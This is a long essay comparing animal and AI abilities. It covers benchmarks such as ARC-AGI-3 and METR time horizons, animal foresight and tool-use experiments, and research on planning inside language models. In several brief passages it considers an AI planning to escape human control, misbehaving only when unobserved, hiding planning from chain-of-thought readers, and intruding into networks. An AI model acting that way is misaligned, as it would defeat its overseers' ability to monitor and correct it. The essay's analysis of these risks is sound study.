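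To measure where AI systems are weak, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They published the results in November in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations.

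The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, did best with 92.4 per cent. Part of the drop is expected, since four independent tries with a 97 per cent chance each will all succeed only about 89 per cent of the time. But some of the smaller models did far worse. One succeeded at least once in nearly every family of questions, but consistently in fewer than one in five.

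On easy tasks in general, models fail less often than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. They also required that a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

Which score matters depends on how the model is used. A company that wants software to pay its invoices needs the model to be right every time. An agent trying to break into someone else's computer can often try again after a failure, so it only needs to succeed once. Unreliability therefore makes a model less useful, but may not make it much less dangerous. When allowed four tries, the top five models succeeded at least once in every family of questions.

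Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which suggests that they often misread the picture before they begin reasoning. This fits LeCun's view that models trained largely on text have a poor grasp of the visible world, although the best models got nearly all of these questions right on a single try.

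### Learning an unfamiliar game

An exam of easy questions tests breadth and reliability, but testing adaptation requires tasks that the system can't have practised. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which has published a series of puzzle tests for this purpose. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, including undoing the last move. It has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games.

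The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a limit on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a five-level game, an AI that can't finish the last level can score at most 67 per cent.

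The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games, though a typical person may not be able to. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered the game for the test if at least two of them finished every level.

In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that point the results supported a sharp contrast between broad models and adaptable people. In June, Lappin (2026) still drew a similar contrast in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concluding that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. For example, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another do well on sentences like those they trained on, but their scores drop quickly on other kinds. Much of his evidence came from older models.

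The contrast disappeared within months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. It did this by writing down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to track the game and plan its moves. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become the first model to score 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

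The two September scores came from different harnesses, the programs that show a model the state of the game and pass back its moves. Under the foundation's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed it when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

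Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness, the program around the model. The foundation had warned about harnesses in the spring. A harness that researchers designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another, because the researchers had in effect supplied the strategy. OpenAI's settings give the model back its own reasoning and contain no hints about the games. Human players also remember what they were just thinking, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people. It measures a model with a working memory, much as the gibbons' success measured gibbons with tools they could reach. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the perfect score in November also needed the special harness.

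A more serious concern is that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. When Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it referred to the colours that the test assigns to those numbers, although nobody had told it what the colours were or which test it was taking. The third test has hidden games that differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but can't rule it out.

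The score also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's ratio, because it counts the actions a model takes in the game but not its training or the thinking it does between moves. Astra's near-perfect run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes. The results show that a model can now learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, but not whether it learns as efficiently relative to everything it has ever taken in. The dog may still be ahead on that measure.

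### Giving machines the animals' tests

Cats can't play these games in their current form, so testing LeCun's claim about the physical world requires tasks that both animals and machines can attempt. Researchers at the University of Cambridge helped build the Animal-AI Environment for this purpose. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe it in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* as a platform for directly comparable experiments on artificial agents, people and other animals. The environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. The player sees it from ground level, moves around and collects coloured balls that stand for food.

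The researchers rebuilt standard animal experiments inside this arena. In a test of object permanence, a ball rolls out of sight behind a wall and the player must look for it. In a detour test, the player can see the food but must first move away from it to get around a barrier, which many dogs fail to do. In a 2019 competition, entrants could train their software on the objects in the arena but did not see the tests beforehand.

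*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with the competition's software on a selection of the tests. The children and the software did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were much better at detours and at finding hidden objects, and both did badly when they had to use a tool. The software had learned by reinforcement learning and other methods, and included no large language models.

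Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same arena. The models received pictures from the arena and replied with simple commands to move and turn. They could complete some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are more than two years old, and the progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current ones would do considerably better on tests of hidden objects and detours.

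ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the comparison with animals, because its games are turn-based and involve no body. A cat that jumps onto a moving branch has to judge distance, speed and its own strength in a fraction of a second. Robots are making progress with physical tasks in unfamiliar places. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. This is a form of adaptation, but the robots were slow and sometimes failed, and no such robot yet matches a cat's agility.

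The claim about cats looks weaker for reasoning about objects. Lea and Osthaus report that cats are no better than dogs at pulling strings, and generally do worse than dogs at working out where an object went when someone moved it inside a container. Even for dogs the evidence is mixed, and most recent experimenters think that dogs that pass this test do so by simple association. So LeCun has good reason to say that cats are better than AI at acting in the physical world, but it is much less clear that they understand it better, if understanding means being able to work out the effect of an unfamiliar arrangement of strings or boxes.

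### Whether evolution presses harder for generality

Karpathy expects animals to be more general than language models because a single serious weakness can kill an animal but only slightly lowers a model's score in training. The models' uneven performance is consistent with this view. GPT-6.2 Astra has helped solve a decades-old problem about networks, yet it belongs to a group of models that sometimes miscount coffee mugs.

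Lampe and colleagues' results with wolves and dogs offer some support too. One explanation is that human care protected dogs from the consequences of solving physical problems badly, so natural selection stopped maintaining the ability. If so, animals keep an ability only as long as their survival depends on it. But the results have other possible explanations, including the wolves' greater persistence.

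Wolves have survived for hundreds of thousands of years without being able to open a latched box, and dogs have prospered even though they get stuck behind fences. Evolution seems to select strongly for reliability at a limited set of tasks. Training on human writing selects less strongly for any one skill, but it covers far more subjects, from tax law to organic chemistry, and it penalizes a model at least slightly for predicting text badly in any of them. This weaker selection has produced systems with a broader range of abilities than animals have.

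The two processes also repair weaknesses at very different speeds. A species that lacks an ability may need thousands of generations to evolve it, if it ever does. AI developers can look for a weakness, collect examples of it and train the next model on them, or change the program around the model, as OpenAI did when it noticed Sol's low scores. A weakness in one model may therefore be gone in the next version. The best result on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent between March and September 2026.

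## Planning towards distant goals

LeCun listed planning among four abilities that cats had and AI lacked. GPT-6 Astra's planning in unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with that claim. But those games are short, and people who worry about AI are usually concerned with longer plans. A system that set out to escape human control would probably have to work towards it for days or months, taking many steps that bring no benefit until the end.

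Some animals may only seem to look that far ahead. A squirrel that buries nuts in October can dig them up in January, but it may know nothing about winter. In the 1960s the Austrian biologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels indoors on liquid food, with nothing to dig in. When he gave them their first nuts, they scratched at the bare floor, pushed the nuts down with their snouts and made the movements of covering them with earth.

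### Four kinds of foresight

At least four processes can make an animal behave as if it had thought ahead. Experimenters tell them apart by changing the animal's circumstances and watching how it responds.

| Process | Why the animal acts | What happens when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct | It inherited the behaviour | It carries on, even where the behaviour is useless |
| Learned habit | The action brought rewards in the past | It adjusts slowly, over many tries |
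| Model-based choice | It predicts what the action will lead to | It adjusts as soon as it learns that the consequences are different |
| Acting for a future need | It predicts a need that it does not feel now | It prepares for the need even while it is satisfied |

Habits change slowly because of the way they form. In a simple version of habit learning, the animal keeps a running estimate V of what an action is worth. After each try it moves V part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

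new V = V + a(r − V)

Here a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a is 0.1 and a horse has always received one unit of food for touching a card, so that V is 1. If the food stops, V falls only to 0.9 after the first try and is still about 0.35 after ten. An animal that plans can work out that touching the card will now bring nothing, and stop at once.

The standard test for this kind of planning changes the value of the reward while the animal is somewhere else. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate the pellets. Back at the lever, with no pellets coming, these rats pressed less than rats whose pellets had stayed harmless. They had never fallen ill after pressing the lever, so they seem to have combined the facts that pressing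 brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. Adams later found that rats kept pressing anyway if they had earned 500 rewards instead of 100, which suggests that the same animal can plan at first and then act out of habit.

So a rat can have a world model in roughly LeCun's sense, at least of a lever and a pellet. It is harder to say how far into the future such models extend.

### Horses that changed their ways overnight

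Evans, Cameron-Whytock and Ijichi (2024), in *Whoa, No-Go*, found evidence that horses do not learn only by habit, although they were studying something else. Many researchers have thought that horses do, partly because the front of a horse's brain, which in other mammals helps to weigh choices against their outcomes, is poorly developed. Evans and colleagues first taught 20 horses to touch a large card with their noses for food. They then added a rule that touching the card earned food only when a lamp on the trainer's body was off. Each weekly session had 28 periods with the lamp off and 12 with it on, each lasting five to twenty seconds.

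After three sessions, none of the horses had mastered the rule, and they went on touching the card whether the lamp was on or off. They might not have understood it, but they also had little reason to care, since a useless touch carried almost no penalty and attending to the lamp takes effort.

To find out which it was, the researchers began penalizing mistakes. From the fourth session, whenever a horse touched the card while the lamp was on, the trainer stepped back, lowered the card and looked down for ten seconds, during which the horse could not earn a reward. Errors should have fallen gradually over the next three sessions if the horses were only now beginning to learn the rule, but immediately if they already knew it.

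The median number of errors per horse dropped immediately, from 12.5, 14.5 and 16 in the first three sessions to 5.5, 7 and 6.5 in the next three. The drop between the third and fourth sessions had a p value of 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a drop that large about twice in a hundred experiments. All but one horse improved.

Evans and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A person stood in front of the horse throughout, as with Clever Hans, though any accidental signals would have been present in the early sessions too. A bigger problem is that session totals don't show when the errors occurred. In a session with a dozen lamp-on periods, a horse could have learned from its first two or three penalties through fast but ordinary habit learning. The penalty may also have reduced the count directly. Previously, a horse could touch the card several times in quick succession, and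 each touch counted as an error, but now the first touch took the card away. The researchers point out that the horse could err again when the card came back, but it still could not make several errors in a quick burst. A count of errors in the first lamp-on period after the horse's first penalty would be more convincing. Even on the generous reading, the horses were looking only a few seconds ahead.

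### Dogs that try things out in thought

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "Popperian" for animals that can test an action in their heads before performing it. He named them after Karl Popper, who wrote that thinking lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Such an animal can imagine touching a hot stove instead of having to learn by trial and error that it burns. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) reviews the evidence that pet dogs belong in this group.

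Reasoning by exclusion means finding the right option by ruling out the others. In a touchscreen version, the animal first learns that one picture is right and another wrong. It then sees the wrong picture beside a new one, and should choose the new one, although nobody has rewarded it for doing so. Further pairs extend the chain. An animal that guessed would get all four test pairs right only one time in sixteen. Most of the parrots that Huber and his colleagues tested managed it, while three of six dogs solved a similar task. A border collie named Rico, who knew the names of more than 200 objects, became famous for a more natural version. When his owner asked for a toy by a name he had never heard, he fetched the only toy he did not know. Sceptics replied that he might have fetched it anyway because he liked new things.

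Dogs may also judge whether a method makes sense before they copy it. In one experiment, dogs watched another dog pull a rod with her paw, which is clumsier than using the mouth. The watching dogs tended to copy the paw when the demonstrator's mouth was free, as though she must have had a reason for using it, but used their own mouths when she had a ball in hers. Human infants show a similar pattern. But when Juliane Kaminski and colleagues repeated the dog experiment in 2011, they did not find this difference.

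An animal that lives with people would also gain from predicting what they will do. In a test with 260 dogs, a person moved food from one bucket to another, and an informant who either had or had not seen the move then pointed the dog to the empty bucket. Most dogs, 61.5 per cent, ignored the advice and went straight to the food. Dogs followed the advice more often when the informant had not seen the move. Huber suggests that they thought these informants were honestly mistaken and the others were deceiving them, but he reached that explanation after seeing the result, which was the reverse of what researchers had found in infants and apes. The 50 terriers in the sample behaved like the infants. A later version with 240 dogs, in which the informants could only hear the food being moved, found no significant difference in how dogs responded to the two kinds of informant.

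The evidence on dogs is therefore mixed even for simple inferences, and these tests involve choices only moments ahead. Huber limits the claim to some behaviour of some pet dogs, and notes that pets are a small minority of the world's dogs.

### Preparing for a need not yet felt

In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis proposed that only humans can prepare for a need they don't yet feel. They called this the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, on whose work they drew. Under this hypothesis, other animals can solve problems and even plan, but only to satisfy a need they have at the time. A wolf may follow a herd for hours while it is hungry, but it would be unable to prepare for tomorrow's hunger when it is full.

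Endel Tulving, a Canadian psychologist who studied memory, based a test of planning for the future on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a party where everyone else is eating chocolate pudding, but she cannot have any because she did not bring a spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. To pass the spoon test, an animal must take along something it will need later in another place, without needing it now or being prompted to take it.

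Tulving linked foresight to episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life, which people use to imagine the future as well as to recall the past. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who had a virus that effectively destroyed his hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for episodic memory. He can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds and cannot imagine his own future. Scrub jays were a natural species to test for foresight because they remember food they have hidden. Researchers call their memory "episodic-like" because it is impossible to tell whether the birds relive the moment of hiding.

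Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues gave the jays a version of the spoon test in 2007. Over six days, each of eight birds woke some mornings in a compartment where it got breakfast and other mornings in one where it did not. In the evenings they got only powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide. Then one evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole nuts, with trays to hide them in in both compartments. The birds hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, one compartment always served peanuts for breakfast and the other dog kibble. When offered both foods in the evening, the jays tended to hide each food in the compartment that did not serve it.

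The birds had no earlier chance to learn that hiding food in those places would benefit them, so the simplest kind of habit cannot explain their behavior. But they may have been somewhat hungry that evening, so the experiment does not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in its strict form. Clayton's group tried to address this objection in the same year by letting jays eat their fill of one food before they hid any. The birds came to hide the food they would want at recovery time, even when they had just eaten their fill of it. However, they did so only after they had experienced earlier recoveries, so learning could explain the result.

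Another explanation is that jays follow a rule of thumb to hide more food in places where they have found little. In 2021, Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues tested this rule and future planning in Eurasian jays, a related species, with two experiments in which each explanation predicted a different pattern of hiding. Neither pattern appeared in either experiment, and the birds spread their food about evenly. In 2023, Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner built a computer model that learned by association and had a memory for hiding events but no ability to imagine the future. It could account for the results of 28 experiments with food-hiding birds. This leaves little in the jays' behaviour that only foresight could explain, though it does not prove that jays work the same way as the model.

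Some apes have saved a tool to use hours later. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught five bonobos and five orang-utans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and set out suitable and useless tools. After a few minutes they moved the ape to a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had not taken. An hour later the ape could go back. The apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back, though some did so on only a few trials. One bonobo and one orang-utan also did this after a 14-hour overnight wait. In a control experiment, the apes earned a treat for bringing the tool back but had no apparatus to use it on. They brought it back less often, so the treat alone probably doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

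Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath published a similar experiment with five ravens in 2017. The birds learned that dropping a particular stone into a box released food. Later, with the box out of sight, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several distractions. The box came back after 15 minutes. The ravens chose the stone about 80 per cent of the time, and nearly 90 per cent when they had to keep it for 17 hours. They did about as well with a token they could trade for food.

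Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the stone and the token had brought the ravens food many times before the test. A bird might therefore pick the stone because it had come to like it, without thinking of the box. In 2018, Johan Lind simulated a learner that assigned value to objects themselves after they had led to food, and it reproduced the pattern of choices in both the ape and the raven experiments. The evidence from apes also varies with the method. In a 2008 study by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, chimpanzees saved tools for later use but not tokens they could exchange.

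Apes and ravens may be able to imagine the next day, but experimenters have not yet ruled out that they choose the useful object because it has brought a reward before. The clearest test would use an object that had never brought one. On present evidence, rats and perhaps horses choose by predicting consequences, but foresight about a need not yet felt remains unproven in any animal except humans.

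### How METR measures long tasks

AI researchers measure planning differently. They mostly test whether a model can complete work that would be impossible without some way of keeping to a goal, rather than whether it looks ahead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do.

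Its researchers first hire professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and time them doing each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program usually checks whether it succeeded. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be repairing a complicated program in which each repair exposes a new fault.

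A model nearly always succeeds at the shortest tasks and fails more often as they get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these results. In the form used in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies it to mathematical puzzles, and with logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so the time horizon h is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

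As an illustration, suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 0.6. A five-hour task is three halvings shorter than 40 hours, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3, or −1.8, and the chance of success is about 86 per cent. The chance falls to 80 per cent at about 8 hours and to about 35 per cent at 80 hours. For a 99 per cent chance of success, tasks could be only about 12 minutes long. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

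GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it had an even chance of success. That chance is an average across tasks, and GPT-5's success rate varied widely between them. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

The horizon has grown very fast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. Later figures come from METR, its researcher Ajeya Cotra, and a news report on METR's latest update.

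| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

By the spring of 2026, the models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and includes tasks that take people far longer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information for it and also gives the current pace, a doubling about every 3.6 months.

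At that pace, growth from 5 to 40 hours (three doublings) takes about 11 months. At the slower long-run rate that METR (2026) found, a doubling every 196 days, it would take about 19 months.

Even forecasters who follow the chart closely have struggled to keep up with it. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. In early March, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, Cotra withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours. Astra's horizon of a working week is at the upper end of the first forecast and well short of the second, although OpenAI has since released a successor. Both forecasts were for the kind of software work METR tested at the time, and the new suite is broader.

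Cotra also doubts that "time horizon" will mean much for longer projects. One person usually has to debug a program alone, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a team can divide up a project that would take one person a year, and much of it may consist of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra expects this to work only in part, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

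### What the curve leaves out

METR's original tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. Real work is usually messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

The November update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that such work is hard to reward in training, since nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was a good choice.

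Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the models, which included the two named in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside the companies with the horizons expected from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The expected horizons were extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the gap agrees with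 METR's finding about messy work.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

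They also found that repeated runs add less information than they would if the runs were independent. With independent runs and the success rates that METR's curve gives, an agent should succeed every time or fail every time on about 60 per cent of tasks, but it did so on 83 per cent. For 29 per cent of the tasks, an expert supplied the human time because the usual timings were missing or unusable.

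Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's general ability directly, their results were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling. So METR's chart seems to track ability quite well even where its units are misleading. Their warning matters more for the future, because the tasks they analysed ran only to about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising in the same way beyond that. METR (2026) has acknowledged that results for recent models depend increasingly on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered some of those results by up to 20 per cent.

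METR's curve compares success at the end of different tasks. It does not show how an agent tires or goes astray during a long job, though people also tend to read it that way. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains, using the curve to estimate how likely an agent is to slip in the tenth hour of a 40-hour task requires assuming that the first ten hours of a long task are just like a ten-hour task. The paper tested this on a controlled task, and the assumption did not hold.

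### Whether models plan internally

An agent could finish a week's work without much foresight if it always took a sensible next step and corrected its mistakes. To find out whether it looks ahead, researchers have to examine what happens inside it.

Some cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, so a route through a maze produces a characteristic sequence. Davies and Clayton report that the cells often run through such sequences when a rat pauses at a fork. The sequences can represent places the rat has been and places ahead of it, as one would expect if it were considering its options.

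*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a comparable case in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. They found that the model, which produces one token at a time, chose the last word of the second line first and then wrote towards it. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, a pattern of activity that stood for "rabbit" appeared, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put in the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led to "green".

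Game-playing networks provide further evidence. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a chess program's network that chose moves without any separate search. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy, in positions with one clear best line. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network trained only by reinforcement learning to push boxes around a maze had formed internal plans for where each box would go. When they altered those plans, the network's moves changed to match. Nobody had built a world model into either system, which counts against LeCun's view that planning requires a different design.

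These plans are short, about a line of verse or a few moves. For longer problems, models usually write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which leaves their plans partly open to inspection. How much they can do without writing anything down indicates how much planning a reader could miss. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The Astra estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in their tests. It measures how much work the model can do internally, but not how much of that work is planning.

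### Hours of delay and hours of work

The raven's 17 hours and GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes measure different things, so they don't show that the raven plans seven times as far ahead. The 17 hours are the delay between choosing the stone and using it, and for most of that time the raven only had to keep the stone. GPT-5's time horizon measures how much skilled work a task contains. A person could choose the stone in seconds, so METR would count the raven's task as very short.

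The two measures also differ in the other direction, because agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model that does work that would take a person a week may look ahead by less than a day on the clock. But a long delay is not evidence of foresight in a computer, since anyone can set an ordinary program to send an email in ten years' time.

The amount of work matters more for judging danger. Breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, each depending on what the last one revealed, and an agent with a longer horizon can complete more of them without help. The horizon is still an imperfect guide. METR's tasks lack the defenders who may notice an intruder in a real network, and deciding whom to deceive or when to stop requires a kind of judgment that models lack. Teams of agents that divide the work could also achieve more than the horizon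 of any one of them suggests.

Delay matters more narrowly, because an AI that meant to misbehave only when nobody was checking would have to keep that aim until its chance came. A model that starts every conversation in the same state would need notes or some other memory to do so, unless training had put the aim into its weights. METR's horizon does not measure this ability. If the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is right, an animal with a full stomach has no reason to prepare for tomorrow, but an agent does not need to feel hunger or anything else to pursue a goal. It keeps working towards one for as long as the program around it keeps running.

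## Tool use by animals and by software agents

An AI agent depends on tools to carry out its plans, because the model inside it can only produce text. People long believed that only humans used tools. Jane Goodall disproved this in the 1960s by showing that chimpanzees use them to catch termites, and researchers have since reported tool use in dolphins, octopuses and crows, as Ara's *Veronika, the first cow to use tools* (2026) recounts. Biologists still disagree about what counts as using a tool, and the question is harder to answer for software.

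### What counts as using a tool

The most widely used definition comes from Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck (2011). Brooks and Yamamoto (2021), in *Dog Stick Chewing*, quote it in full. It has four conditions:

- The tool is an object outside the user's body. It must be loose, or at least free to move, like a hook on a rope.
- The user holds and directly manipulates it, either during use or beforehand.
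- The user is responsible for positioning it so that it works.
- The user employs it to change the form, position or condition of something more efficiently. That can be another object, another organism or the user itself.

A horse that uses a stick in its mouth to scrape hay towards itself meets all four conditions for tool use. Kicking an apple tree to bring down the fruit does not meet them all, because the horse cannot pick up the tree.

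A dog chewing a stick is a harder case, but Brooks and Yamamoto argue that it often qualifies as tool use. The stick is loose, the dog steadies it between its front paws and moves it to reach particular teeth, and the chewing may ease teething pain or clean the teeth. Researchers readily call the sticks that people on several continents have traditionally chewed to clean their teeth tools. But the argument depends on the dog getting some benefit, which nobody had measured when Brooks and Yamamoto wrote. Without a benefit, the dog may only be playing. They conclude that some tool use takes little intelligence, not that dogs are cleverer than people thought.

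*Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) argues that broad definitions of tool use hide what matters about tools in the evolution of intelligence. It favours a narrower concept called tooling, proposed by Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam. In tooling, an animal grasps an object and deliberately controls the contact between that object and a target. Throwing a stone is not tooling, because the thrower has no control after letting go. Ravens that dropped a stone into a box to release food were not tooling either. These actions can still be difficult, and aimed throwing takes careful planning because the thrower cannot correct it. Of the 201 varieties of tool use drawn from Shumaker's catalogue, Colbourne and colleagues could classify only 81 as tooling.

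A language model that calls a calculator fails Shumaker's test on a literal reading, because it has no body to hold anything with. *Tool manipulation by rats (Rattus norvegicus) according to the position of food* adopts a definition by Robert St Amant and Thomas Horton that also counts controlling an object to affect the flow of information between the user and its surroundings. A language model could meet this definition, but only if "object" includes software. The label matters little for judging danger, because an agent that sends a bank transfer moves the money whether or not the banking software counts as a tool.

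Asking what an animal or software agent can do with tools is more useful than asking only whether it uses them. An animal may be able to use a tool without being able to choose, make or combine tools.

| Skill | Animal example | AI agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Using | A horse scrapes hay closer with a stick | Sending a sum to a calculator |
| Choosing | A cow picks the smooth end of a brush for tender skin | Searching the web, not calculating, to find today's exchange rate |
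| Making | A New Caledonian crow shapes a twig into a hook | Writing a program to sort thousands of files |
| Combining | A chimpanzee opens a termite nest with a stout stick and fishes in it with a thin one | Downloading data with one tool and drawing a chart with another |

Combining tools can also mean using one tool to get another. In one task in *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour*, children had to use a stick to fetch a pipe cleaner, then use the pipe cleaner to fetch a reward.

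Biologists also distinguish stereotyped from flexible tool use. An antlion, an insect larva that lives at the bottom of a sand pit, throws sand at its prey in the same inherited way in every situation, much as the hand-reared squirrels tried to bury nuts in a bare floor. A flexible user adjusts its choice of tool and its technique to the task. Brooks and Yamamoto describe a spectrum between the two, with learned responses and trial and error in the middle.

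### A cow with a brush

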